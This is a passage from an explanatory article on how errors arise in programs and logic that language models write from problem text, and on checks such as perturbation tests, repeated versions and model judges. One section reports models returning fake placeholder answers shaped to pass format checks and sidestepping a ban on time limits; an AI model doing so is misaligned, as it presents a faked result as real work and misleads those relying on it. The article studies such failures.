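| Qwen 3 32B | 369 | 56 | 15.2% |
| OptMATH 32B (specialized) | 189 | 52 | 27.5% |
| SIRL 32B (specialized) | 188 | 70 | 37.2% |
| LLMOPT 14B (specialized) | 77 | 41 | 53.2% |

Counting optimal results would put Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.5. Counting correct answers reverses the order, 442 to 447.

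Most failures were easy to detect. The eleven general models failed 1,907 times, and in 1,569 cases the program crashed, ran out of time or otherwise ended without an optimal result. In the other 338, the program returned a wrong value. This is a minimum count of the hard-to-detect errors, because the test compared only the objective value. A program that omitted the stock limit, for example, would still pass on an order of 40 doses.

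The wrong values were also concentrated in certain kinds of task. Two groups, containing 51 of the 561 tasks, produced 109 of the 338 wrong values. One of these groups, with five tasks, suits column generation, a method in which a program starts with a few of the possible options (such as delivery routes) and adds more as needed. The models reported an optimum 41 times on these five tasks, and 15 of those answers were right. One possible reason is that a program that never adds the missing options still gets an optimal status for the options it has.

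### Choosing a target language

A language model can express the same constraints in several languages, and the choice of language affects both how many problems it solves and how many of its answers are wrong. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison. It used 100 problems in areas such as scheduling, packing and routing, 58 without an objective and 42 with one. Each problem came with many sets of input data, or instances, 4,577 in total.

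GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs in three setups. In plain Python, the model had to write the search itself. In the other two, it wrote constraints and the CP-SAT solver did the search. It wrote these constraints either in Python with OR-Tools or in MiniZinc, a language made for stating constraints. Each program had to work for every instance of its problem. The model could revise a program up to four times if it crashed, returned output in the wrong format or ran too long, but received no feedback on whether its answers were correct.

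A trusted program, the reference verifier, then checked every answer returned within 256 seconds. The table gives the share of instances with an answer, the share with a correct answer, and the fidelity ratio, which is the second share divided by the first.

| Model | Target | Returned | Correct | Fidelity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Python | 78.1% | 63.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OR-Tools | 78.6% | 70.2% | 89.3% |
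| GPT-5.3-Codex | MiniZinc | 56.5% | 52.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Python | 70.8% | 60.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OR-Tools | 81.6% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniZinc | 58.8% | 54.4% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Python | 47.8% | 29.1% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | OR-Tools | 52.3% | 43.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiniZinc | 33.8% | 30.0% | 88.8% |

These scores cover only the 2,565 instances that the reference solver could settle within 256 seconds, so the hardest ones are missing. The DeepSeek figures are also uncertain because the paper's separate breakdown of wrong answers lists more than these figures reflect. Using that breakdown would lower DeepSeek's fidelity ratio to about 71% with OR-Tools and 50% with plain Python.

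OR-Tools gave the most correct answers for every language model, and MiniZinc gave the highest fidelity ratio. Since both use the same solver, the difference comes from the modeling language. Wang and colleagues suggest that language models are more fluent in Python, and that MiniZinc's type and structure checks reject some faulty constraint models before they return an answer. These checks can't detect a forgotten constraint. Part of MiniZinc's advantage may also come from answering fewer instances, if the unanswered ones are harder.

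The choice between OR-Tools and MiniZinc depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For every 100 instances, GPT-5.3-Codex gives 18 more correct answers with OR-Tools than with MiniZinc, but also about four more silent failures. OR-Tools is therefore better unless the harm from one silent failure outweighs the benefit of four or five more correct answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the break-even point is about three correct answers per silent failure. OR-Tools is a better choice than plain Python here, since it had more correct answers and a higher fidelity ratio with all three models.

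### What went wrong in 750 silent failures

With OR-Tools, the verifier found 837 answers that broke the rules of their problem. Wang and colleagues examined the 750 from the twelve worst problems and traced all of them to errors in the translation.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped constraint | 38% | A long description lists nine rules and the program contains seven |
| Output format mismatch | 36% | The program and the verifier mark an unused item differently |
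| Recalled template | 16% | The program solves a better-known problem with a similar name |
| Misread placeholder value | 10% | A cost of 0 means "free", but the program takes it as "no road" |

The 750 failures come from only 24 programs, because a mistake in one program can cause dozens of instances to fail. The shares would probably be quite different with another set of problems.

**Dropped constraints** were most common in problems with long descriptions, where some rules appear in the prose and others in the notes on input and output. The resulting program is still consistent and the solver reports success, so the revision rounds had no reported error to correct.

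**Format mismatches** may reflect problems with the benchmark more than with the models. In the kidney exchange problem, a program matches patients with donors and returns the next pair in the chain for each patient–donor pair. All three models marked an unmatched pair by listing it as its own successor. The verifier rejected this, although the problem description did not specify how to mark such pairs. If GPT-5.3-Codex's 51 answers with format mismatches were otherwise correct, accepting them would raise its fidelity ratio with OR-Tools from 89% to about 92%. Dropped constraints make up 59% of the audited failures when format mismatches are excluded.

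**Recalled templates** are a version of answering a more familiar question. In the Travelling Purchaser problem, a buyer with a shopping list chooses which markets to visit so that travel and purchases together cost as little as possible. The buyer may skip markets. Both GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the constraint for the better-known Travelling Salesman problem, in which the route must visit every city:

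```python
arcs = [(i, j, x[i, j]) for i, j in x]
model.AddCircuit(arcs)                           # faulty: no city can be skipped

arcs += [(i, i, skip[i]) for i in markets]       # a loop lets the route skip a city
model.AddCircuit(arcs)
```

GPT-5.3-Codex **misread a placeholder** in a route-planning problem named after the video game character Mario. A fuel cost of 0 meant a free move, but the model treated it as "no connection" and so banned every free move.

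The last two examples add restrictions, so they should lead to plans that are legal but too expensive, but the verifier recorded them as rule-breaking. For the Travelling Purchaser, this is partly because the programs also failed to link purchases to visits properly, and Wang and colleagues attribute half of those failures to a dropped constraint. But the verifier's categories probably don't separate under-constraint from over-constraint cleanly, so the few answers it labelled "suboptimal" (at most 15% of the wrong answers for any model with OR-Tools) may understate how often over-constraint occurs.

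### Mistakes in the search

A plain Python program can state all the rules correctly and still fail because its search is faulty. It may discard a good option too early or stop at the first acceptable solution instead of the best one.

Some programs return a made-up answer when the search takes too long. One problem is to fit a set of smaller squares exactly into a large one. GPT-5.3-Codex's program didn't try if there were more than 34 squares or if the large one was more than 90 units wide:

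```python
if n > 34 or size > 90:
    return {"placements": [[0, 0] for _ in range(n)]}
```

This puts every square in the same corner. The output has the right format, so a format-only check accepts it. DeepSeek-V3.2 did something similar on a chess problem and included a code comment about hoping for the best. The instructions banned time limits, but these programs limited the problem size or the number of search steps instead.

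Wang and colleagues estimate that search mistakes caused about 63% of GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong answers in plain Python, 51% of DeepSeek-V3.2's and 29% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. They counted an error as a search mistake if the same model solved the problem using OR-Tools. This is only a rough test, because a model might state a rule correctly in one language and wrongly in another.

### Asking for a faster program

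Li and colleagues compared the models' programs with an efficient reference program for each task. A system of AI agents built the reference programs, and human experts reviewed them. For every model, most of the correct programs took longer to solve than the reference. In one production-planning task, GPT-5.5's program needed 236 times as much solver time as the reference.

Asking a language model for a faster program does not reliably produce one. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a prompt that also requested efficiency techniques, such as tighter limits on variables and extra constraints to narrow the search. The typical speed-up was between 3% and 12%, and many instances became slower. For GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of correct answers changed by less than four percentage points. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with OR-Tools, it fell from 43.9% to 36.5%, and the fidelity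 ratio fell from 83.9% to 67.8%.

The averages conceal some severe failures. One task was to cover all the bus routes with as few driver shifts as possible, and the input included a lower limit on the number of shifts. GPT-5.3-Codex's first MiniZinc program searched for the minimum. With the efficiency prompt, it assumed that the lower limit was the answer:

```
solve minimize total_shifts;

constraint total_shifts = min_num_shifts;    % faulty
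solve satisfy;
```

The second version is faster if the limit is achievable, but usually it wasn't, and accuracy on the problem fell from 75% to 8%. On a problem about printing templates, the same model invented an upper limit on one quantity, which excluded the best solution on some instances and cut accuracy from 100% to 43%. On a puzzle about connecting pairs of numbers on a grid, it expanded a correct 40-line program to 156 lines, and the solver could no longer finish.

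Some changes did help. For the problem of finding a knight's tour of a chessboard, GPT-5.3-Codex first found a tour with a simple rule and gave it to the solver, which raised accuracy from 7% to 57%. This was safe because any valid tour is a correct answer. When a problem has an objective, the same method can exclude the best solution, unless the program passes the first solution as a hint that the solver may ignore. Wang and colleagues recommend having the model state the variables, constraints and objective, and checking any speed-up separately. Keeping the slower version makes that check easier, since both versions should give the same answer on small instances.

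### Errors in the answer keys

Most scores for optimization modelling depend on a benchmark's list of correct answers, and these lists have been unreliable. Xiao and colleagues found errors in at least 26.4% of the problems in NL4Opt and at least 54.0% of those in IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial problems. Zhang and colleagues' team of optimization researchers reviewed the test sets four times and found that 50% of IndustryOR, 51% of Mamo-Complex and 41% of OptMATH needed correction or clarification. The faults included missing data, wrong answers, problems with no solution, and uncertainty about whether a quantity had to be a whole number.

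Using the same method, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B scored between 40% and 60% on the original problems and between 70% and 90% on the corrected ones. Many of the apparent misformalizations were therefore faults in the test.

Peran and colleagues call the published scores optimistic upper limits because of these errors, but the result for GPT-OSS-20B suggests that the scores may be too low. A wrong answer key causes a faithful program to be marked incorrect, which lowers the score. It can also raise the score of a model that has learned the same mistakes, which may happen because the training data has similar faults. When Zhang and colleagues regenerated the answers for IndustryOR's 2,700 training problems, 602 differed from the originals. They used a language model with expert hints and took the most common of 64 answers for each problem, so some of the new answers may also be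 wrong.

Researchers disagree about the scale of the problem. *Solver-Informed RL* (2025) refers to "minor errors" in the test sets but still corrected two of the sets before using them. *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses the corrected versions from Xiao and colleagues. Because papers use different corrections, their scores on a benchmark of the same name may not be comparable.

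### Translating sentences into logic

Logic problems need the same kind of translation, but into a set of formulas, and the solver derives what follows from them. First-order logic has two quantifiers, ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is at least one"), and an arrow, →, for "if … then".

The table shows formalizations of the sentence "Every night nurse reports to a doctor." N(x) means that x is a night nurse, D(y) that y is a doctor, and R(x, y) that x reports to y. The first row is correct, and each of the others contains one error. The last column gives the solver's answer when it is also given the fact that Ana is a night nurse and asked whether she reports to a doctor.

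| Version | Formula | Meaning | Ana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | ∀x (N(x) → ∃y (D(y) ∧ R(x, y))) | Every night nurse reports to some doctor | Yes |
| Wrong quantifier | ∃x (N(x) → ∃y (D(y) ∧ R(x, y))) | True if anything at all is not a night nurse | Unknown |
| Wrong direction | ∀x (∃y (D(y) ∧ R(x, y)) → N(x)) | Everyone who reports to a doctor is a night nurse | Unknown |
| Wrong scope | ∃y (D(y) ∧ ∀x (N(x) → R(x, y))) | All night nurses report to the same doctor | Yes |
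| Swapped arguments | ∀x (N(x) → ∃y (D(y) ∧ R(y, x))) | Every night nurse has a doctor who reports to them | Unknown |

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists these four errors and three more that arise when a problem has several sentences: adding a statement that isn't in the text, omitting one that is, and writing formulas that contradict each other.

A formula, like a set of constraints, can be too strong or too weak. The version with the wrong scope is too strong. It gives the right answer about Ana, but it would also imply that Ana and a night nurse called Ben report to the same doctor, which doesn't follow from the sentence. A formula that is too weak can't settle some questions that the text answers, and this is hard to detect when "unknown" is a permitted answer. The version with the wrong direction has both faults, because it can't settle the question about Ana and would imply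 that a porter who reports to a doctor is a night nurse.

English often leaves the quantifier unstated. *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) describes confusion between sentence forms as a common mistake and gives the example "A pineapple is a fruit with spiky skin". Here "a pineapple" means every pineapple, while in "A pineapple is on the table" it means one.

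McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning*, sort translation errors by what it takes to find them. A syntactic error, such as a wrong symbol or a stray English sentence, stops the solver from reading the formulas. A semantic error leaves them readable but gives a wrong result, so it is a misformalization. They call a semantic error shallow if someone could correct it without seeing the original text. For example, one translation turned "Negative numbers are brown" into `brown(negative)`, which states that a single object called "negative" is brown, but the intended meaning is clear from the formula. Finding a deep error requires comparing the formula with the text. One translation of "Each integer is not fruity" stated that everything fruity is an integer, which doesn't look wrong on its own because it could be a rule in a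 made-up world.

Three models from late 2023 were tested on artificial puzzles worded so regularly that a simple grammar could produce the correct formulas for comparison. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 made about one deep error per 100 problems, GPT-3.5 about 32 and Gemini-Pro about 37. Over 80% of the faulty translations contained a semantic error. Syntactic errors have become even rarer since then. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) builds each formula from small parts in a fixed structure and gets up to 99% of them syntactically correct, even with small models. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) points out that parsers and theorem provers don't detect the remaining semantic errors.

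The choice of formal language matters for logic as well. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, had GPT-4 translate the same problems into three languages. On puzzles about ordering objects, GPT-4 scored 90% with a constraint language and 42% with first-order logic. On problems made of if-then rules, it scored 63.8% with the constraint language and 95.5% with first-order logic.

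Most of the gap on the ordering puzzles comes from formulas that the solver couldn't run. Only 32% of the first-order translations ran, and 89% of those gave the right answer. The 42% appears to include random guesses for the rest, since guessing among five options would add the missing 14 points. The third language, logic programming, did worse, mostly through silent failures. Its translations ran on 74% of the ordering puzzles but gave the wrong answer on more than half of those, or about 43% of all the puzzles. When GPT-4 chose the language for each problem, it scored 96% on a mixture of the study's three problem sets, compared with 80% for first-order logic alone.

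## Testing a program that has already run

When a program has run without an error and there is no answer key, someone can still check it against a rough estimate, the problem text, a case small enough to solve by hand, or another program. These checks take anywhere from a few seconds of mental arithmetic to a dozen or more extra calls to a language model. They cannot prove that the program matches the problem, because the problem is stated only in words, but each can expose some kinds of error.

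### Checking the size of the answer

The easiest check is to work out a range from the problem text and see whether the answer falls inside it. In the vial problem, 180 injections of 1.5 mL use 270 mL, so the clinic needs at least 27 vials of 10 mL. It can't need more than 180, one for each injection. This range rules out the answers 3 and 18, but not 27 or 28.

A range check detects errors of scale, sign and type, such as a negative number of cars or half a vial. It misses any error smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. The estimate must come from a fresh reading of the text, because a checker who takes "10 mL" to mean ten doses will expect 18 vials and accept that answer.

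### Putting the answer back into the problem

The next check is whether the answer satisfies each sentence of the original problem. At six injections per vial, 27 vials provide 162 injections and 28 provide 168, both short of the required 180. Thirty vials provide exactly 180. Because the question asks how many vials the clinic needs, the check should also cover 29, which provide only 174.

For an optimization problem, this check needs the whole plan, not just its cost. The vaccine order that exceeded the supplier's stock fails when checked against the sentence about that stock. The order from the program that required exactly 52 doses passes because it breaks no rule, although it costs more than necessary. Substitution can show that a plan breaks a rule, but not that a better plan exists. It therefore detects missing constraints when the plan violates them, but misses extra constraints and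 wrong objectives if the plan still follows the rules.

### Solving a tiny case by hand

Substitution tests one answer, so it can't expose a faulty program that happens to get that answer right. Users can test the program itself by replacing the numbers in the problem with smaller ones, solving that version by hand, and checking whether the program gives the same answer.

Suppose the clinic opens on 3 March only. For 12 injections it needs two vials, and for 13 it needs a third. These are the results from the correct vial program and the five faulty ones:

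| Program | 12 injections | 13 injections |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 3 |
| 10 mL read as 10 doses | 2 | 2 |
| Dose of 0.15 mL | 1 | 1 |
| End date lost | 0 | 0 |
| Leftovers pooled | 2 | 2 |
| Leftovers pooled within each day | 2 | 2 |

The case with 12 injections exposes only two of the five faulty programs, while the case with 13 exposes all of them, including the last, which answers the original problem correctly. A tiny case is useful when breaking any one rule would change its answer.

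Tiny cases can also reveal assumptions. When the clinic gives three injections on each of two days, it needs one vial if staff keep opened vials overnight and two if they don't. The "correct" program prints 1, so it assumes they do.

This check requires a program that accepts new numbers, and it can miss errors that appear only when many rules interact. If a language model supplies the expected answers, it may repeat the misreading that produced the program.

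### Changing an input and predicting the effect

A perturbation test changes one input and compares the new result with a prediction from the problem text. Suppose a workshop makes *x* chairs and *y* stools, earning $30 per chair and $20 per stool. A chair takes two hours and a stool takes one, and 100 hours are available. The storeroom holds 80 items, and the workshop can sell at most 15 chairs. The problem is to

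maximize 30*x* + 20*y* subject to 2*x* + *y* ≤ 100, *x* + *y* ≤ 80 and *x* ≤ 15, with *x* and *y* non-negative.

The best plan is 15 chairs and 65 stools, for $1,750. A program that omits the limit on chairs chooses 20 chairs and 60 stools and reports $1,800, which looks just as believable. If the chair limit is changed to 0, the workshop can make only stools and has room for 80, so the profit must be $1,600. The correct program then reports $1,600, while the faulty one still reports $1,800.

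```python
from scipy.optimize import linprog

def profit(chair_limit):
    result = linprog([-30, -20],               # linprog minimizes, hence the signs
                     A_ub=[[2, 1], [1, 1]], b_ub=[100, 80],
                     bounds=[(0, chair_limit), (0, None)])
    return -result.fun

profit(15)      # 1750
profit(0)       # 1600
profit(None)    # 1800: no limit on chairs
```

The size of the change matters, as a second faulty program shows. This one has the chair limit but omits the limit on hours.

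| Change | Correct | No limit on chairs | No limit on hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,750 | $1,800 | $1,750 |
| Chair limit from 15 to 14 | $1,740 | $1,800 | $1,740 |
| Chair limit from 15 to 0 | $1,600 | $1,800 | $1,600 |
| Hours from 100 to 96 | $1,750 | $1,760 | $1,750 |
| Hours from 100 to 0 | $0 | $0 | $1,750 |

The chair limit is binding because the best plan reaches it, so lowering it by one chair reduces the profit. The limit on hours is not binding, because the best plan takes only 95 of the 100 hours. Cutting that limit to 96 doesn't change the correct program's result, which stays the same as the result of a program with no limit on hours. The two results differ only if the limit is cut below 95. Cutting it to zero is best, because the right answer is then obvious from the text.

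*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test. A language model lists the limits, requirements and costs in the problem. The system then makes an extreme change to each one, such as dividing a capacity by 1,000 or multiplying demand by 100, and solves the problem again. If the best value changes by less than 5%, the system treats that item as probably missing from the program and requests a repair. It treats a change of 5% to 30% as uncertain, and a larger change, or no solution at all, as evidence that the item is present. Testing the workshop's chair limit this way would lower the correct program's profit by 8.6%, which counts as uncertain.

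Peran and colleagues credit this work with exposing a large gap between programs that run and programs that are correct. The figures come from 190 retail planning problems, each with 10 to 30 constraints such as shelf life, storage and delivery times. With a plain prompt, 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs returned a solution that satisfied their own constraints. Only one program (0.5%) gave the right value to within 0.01%, and 3.7% were within 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a smaller gap, with 72.1% running and 22.6% correct.

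Claude's accuracy rose from 22.6% to 31.1%, and a breakdown by Lian and colleagues shows that the whole rise came from a structured prompt, which made the model write out the mathematics before the code. Peran and colleagues attribute the rise to perturbation testing instead. The table gives Claude's results as each component was added, including those on MAMO-ComplexLP, a set of 203 shorter problems.

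| Components | Retail, ran | Retail, correct | MAMO-ComplexLP, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 72.1% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| Structured prompt | 93.7% | 31.1% | 73.9% |
| Also repairing failed runs | 99.5% | 31.1% | 75.4% |
| Also perturbation tests | 100.0% | 31.1% | 79.8% |

Perturbation tests helped on the shorter problems, where errors were more often a single missing constraint or cost. They led to 11 wrong programs being corrected and 2 correct ones being made wrong. On the retail problems, all the programs eventually ran, but more than two-thirds were still wrong. Lian and colleagues explain that most of these described a different but consistent inventory system. For example, language models often number shelf life backwards, so that fresh stock expires first. The results of such a program still change when storage shrinks or demand rises.

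### Limits of perturbation tests

The 5% threshold can also flag correct programs. If chairs earned $10 instead of $30, the best plan would contain no chairs, so changing the limit on them would have no effect even in a correct program. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) ran their own version of the threshold test on 326 correct models, and it flagged 54.9% of them.

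One proposal is to use tests that a correct model can never fail. For instance, raising a capacity must not make the best result worse. If the only aim is to minimize cost, removing every requirement must bring the cost to zero. Swapping all the figures for two interchangeable products must leave the result unchanged. These tests flagged none of the 326 correct models and took about 25 quick solver runs per model.

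Such tests are poor at finding missing constraints. Li and Hai deleted one constraint at a time to create 846 faulty models. The threshold test flagged 86.8% of these. Li and Hai's own tests flagged 42.9% with access to a correct formulation and none without it. If changing a limit has no effect, the limit may be missing from the program or it may not be binding. A test that never flags a correct program has to let both cases pass. Someone who can predict the exact result from the problem text, such as zero profit when no hours are available, can tell which it is.

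Checking against an answer key would also have missed some of these faulty models, because deleting the constraint left the best value unchanged in 42% of them.

Unit errors are also hard to find this way. Doubling the dose in the vial problem doubles the correct answer from 30 to 60, but it also doubles the answer of the program with the misplaced decimal point from 3 to 6. When Li and Hai made one number in a model ten times too large, their tests detected 38.8% of the errors, and nearly all of those detections came from swapping interchangeable products.

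Their guarantee against false alarms also depends on each number having the right label, such as "capacity" or "cost". When a language model supplied the labels, the tests flagged 155 of 562 programs that had given the right value. A closer review found that 36 of these were faulty and that the other 119 were flagged because of mislabelled numbers.

### Writing the program several times

Another check is to have one or more models write the program again without seeing the earlier version. If a problem has one right answer and two programs give different answers, at least one program is wrong. Matching answers are much weaker evidence that the programs are right, because both may contain the same misreading of the problem.

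Suppose each of two programs is wrong on 20% of problems. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of problems, and they will usually give different wrong answers. Even if one in ten of these double errors match, only about 0.6% of matching answers are wrong. Now suppose that half of each program's errors come from misleading wording that causes the same error in both. Both programs then give the same wrong answer on 10% of problems, and about 12% of matching answers are wrong. Adding more programs and taking the most common answer can't reduce the error rate below 10%.

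In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such shared failures to shared readings of ambiguous specifications, common designs and similar reasoning. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revisited the experiment with programs from 23 language models in three programming languages. Combining versions still improved reliability on average, so shared failures reduce the benefit of voting but don't remove it.

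Multiple-choice tests measure more directly how often models make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The majority probably fell short partly because weaker models had an equal vote. The 87% probably overstates how often models would agree on a wrong numerical answer, since a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options.

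*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer at a rate well above chance. For two related Llama models, the rate was 97%, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same developer agreed more, as did more accurate models, so using two strong models doesn't ensure independent errors. Some of the agreement among accurate models could come from faulty answer keys, which would count two correct answers as the same mistake.

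Programs show the same pattern. The ten programs that Richter and Papadakis compared for each task sometimes all contained the same mistake. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of solver languages, all three models failed on the same problems.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, used a stricter test than comparing answers. Six Qwen2.5 models each wrote a mathematical formulation and a program for each of 3,034 optimization problems, giving 18,204 pairs. A solver then checked whether the two versions in each pair allowed the same solutions and ranked them in the same order. It proved this for 7,867 pairs, but only 58% of those gave the right answer. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the wrong answers, but in many pairs both versions must contain the same error, which is unsurprising because each model wrote both in one response.

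The system could also rebuild one version from the other and revise some of the programs. This raised the share of matching pairs from 43.2% to 88.2%, but the share with the right answer rose only from 27.1% to 40.2%.

Programs should share fewer misreadings if different models write them from differently worded versions of the problem. Using different solution methods helps less. Comparing a program with one that tries every combination can expose a faulty search, but it can't reveal a rule that both programs omit.

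### Translating the program back into words

A round-trip check starts with a formal version of a text, translates it into ordinary language, and then formalizes that description without using the original. If the two formal versions differ, at least one of the three translations has changed the meaning.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applied this to 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translated the rules into logic, and a solver checked whether the two formal versions of each rule were equivalent. On the first attempt, they were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the legal code.

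The researchers then compared two ways to repair the mismatches, allowing up to three rounds per rule. One method repeated all three translations. In the other, a model identified the first incorrect translation, corrected it, and repeated the later ones. The table gives the share of rules whose two versions matched at the end.

| Rules | Translating model | No repair | Repeat everything | Targeted repair | Targeted repair with Claude's diagnosis |
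|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

Targeted repair worked well when Claude diagnosed the fault. GPT-5.2 located the fault in the first translation in 83% of rounds on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules, so its repairs usually repeated the whole process. This was mostly because the instructions told the model to check the translations in order and stop at the first fault. When the researchers asked it to consider all three together, it chose the first translation in only 9% and 16% of cases. Claude's small lead over simple repetition on the wildlife rules disappeared when the researchers ran the experiment twice more.

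These percentages measure agreement, and the repairs continue until the two versions agree. To check whether the meaning was also preserved, Amrollahi and colleagues had a separate language model compare the original rules with their back-translations. It found a serious difference in about 16% of the rules that passed the round-trip check and 29% of those that failed.

One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful to the rule and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor errors. The sample is small, but it suggests that most failures occur because the meaning changed in one of the two later translations, not because the original formalization was wrong.

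The check misses an error that carries over into the program's description. The description of the vial program that pools leftovers would be something like "multiply the number of injections by the dose, divide by the vial size and round up". Anyone who formalizes that sentence will write the same faulty program, because the first translation dropped the rule about leftovers. The check may catch the error in the program that loses an end date. If its description says "from 3 March to 17 March", the second version may count 15 days instead of 14.

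### Testing what a formal statement implies

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, test a formal statement by checking its logical connections to other statements. A language model reads the original sentence and writes probes, which are statements that should follow from it, should not follow from it, or should imply it. The probes are translated into Lean, and proof software tries to prove each connection.

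Two probes can test a formula for "Every night nurse reports to a doctor". If Ana is a night nurse, it should follow that she reports to a doctor, but it should not follow that all night nurses report to the same doctor. The first probe exposes a formula whose implication runs in the wrong direction, and the second exposes one with the wrong quantifier scope. Both kinds of probe are necessary because a formula that is too strong implies everything the correct one does, so only a probe that should not follow can expose it.

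On 2,183 pairs of sentences and Lean statements, the method detected 89.6% of the unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A language model acting as judge detected 63.3%. The method alters the sentence, for example by dropping a condition, and asks for probes that distinguish the two versions, so that the probes target likely mistakes.

Mohammad and Sheikh describe this as certifying equivalence, but their guarantee for a finite set of probes assumes that each probe has a reasonable chance of exposing the error and that the proof software can settle each probe. In practice, the software missed about 7% of the available proofs within its 30-second limit. The probes also depend on a language model's reading of the sentence. If that model shares the translator's misreading, the faulty statement will behave as expected. Some differences in mathematical convention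 don't affect what a statement implies in any of the probes, so the method can't detect them.

### Asking another model to judge

The simplest way to use a second language model is to show it the problem and the program and ask whether they match. This takes only one call, but the answer comes without proof. Li and Hai compared several language-model judges with solver-based tests on 132 programs they had altered and 60 correct ones.

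| Check | Altered models flagged | Correct models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai's solver tests | 47.7% | 0% |
| Threshold perturbation test | 78.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as judge | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash as judge | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, majority of five verdicts | 93.2% | 11.7% |

Twenty-four of the alterations were harmless or had no effect on any test run, so no check needed to flag them. In most of their false alarms, the judges flagged a model for allowing fractions, though the reference formulation allowed them too.

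A false alarm rate of 20% matters more when most programs are correct. Suppose 10 out of 100 programs are wrong. A judge with DeepSeek-V4-flash's single-verdict rates would flag about 9 of them, but also 18 of the 90 correct programs, so two-thirds of its flags would be mistaken. With five verdicts per program, slightly more than half of its flags would be mistaken.

*Opt-Verifier* has a language model judge both the structure of an optimization model and the solution it returns. It reports about 20% better solving accuracy than a standard prompt, and accuracy dropped when either check was missing. When Zhang and colleagues tested the structural check on pairs of mathematical model and code, it flagged 86.9% of the pairs that differed, but also 58.2% of those that matched. Not all of these were false alarms, because many matching pairs misrepresented the problem. But in one clear mistake,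 the judge rejected a solution with a certified value of 34 in favour of an alternative whose costs total 37.

A judge that has just read the problem may also misread the program as matching it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing the work between two models. The first translates the formal version into English without seeing the original requirement, and the second compares the two English texts. In one case, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the formal version removed the last. The first model described the result as containing "all elements except the last one", and the second flagged the conflict.

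The benchmark contains 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four formal languages. About a third are rewrites that look different but mean the same thing, so a judge can't score well just by noticing edits. The score is the average of the share of faithful pairs the judge accepts and the share of faulty pairs it rejects. The two-step method scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the language. A single judge given the same advice about harmless rewrites and common errors scored 4.2 to 6.0 points lower.

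Most of the improvement came from accepting more of the faithful pairs. On Lean, the two-step method rejected fewer of the faulty pairs than a single judge did (88.4% compared with 95.9%), so a single judge may be preferable there if missing an error is much worse than a false alarm. Showing the first model the requirement lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points. Showing the second model the formal version as well lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

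Amster and colleagues also tried four judges, using the variant in which the judge sees the formal version. The two-step method improved the weakest judge by up to 27 points but did not improve the strongest.

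## Reviewing the program by hand

A person can also compare the program with the problem, as a language-model judge does. In controlled studies, people doing this approved many faulty pieces of code and were about as confident when wrong as when right. They did better when they could compare the text with the code clause by clause, so a fixed list of things to compare helps.

### An order for the review

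Before looking at the code, the reviewer should read the problem and write down its numbers, rules and question. Someone who starts with the code can check every line and still miss a rule that the code leaves out. Six checks then cover the kinds of error described so far. The table applies them to the vial program that pools leftovers within each day. That program prints the correct answer, so checking the answer alone would not reveal an error.

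```python
days = 17 - 3 + 1
injections = days * 12
dose_ml = 1500 / 1000
doses_per_vial = math.floor(10 / dose_ml)
vials = days * math.ceil(12 * dose_ml / 10)      # prints 30
```

| Check | What the reviewer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
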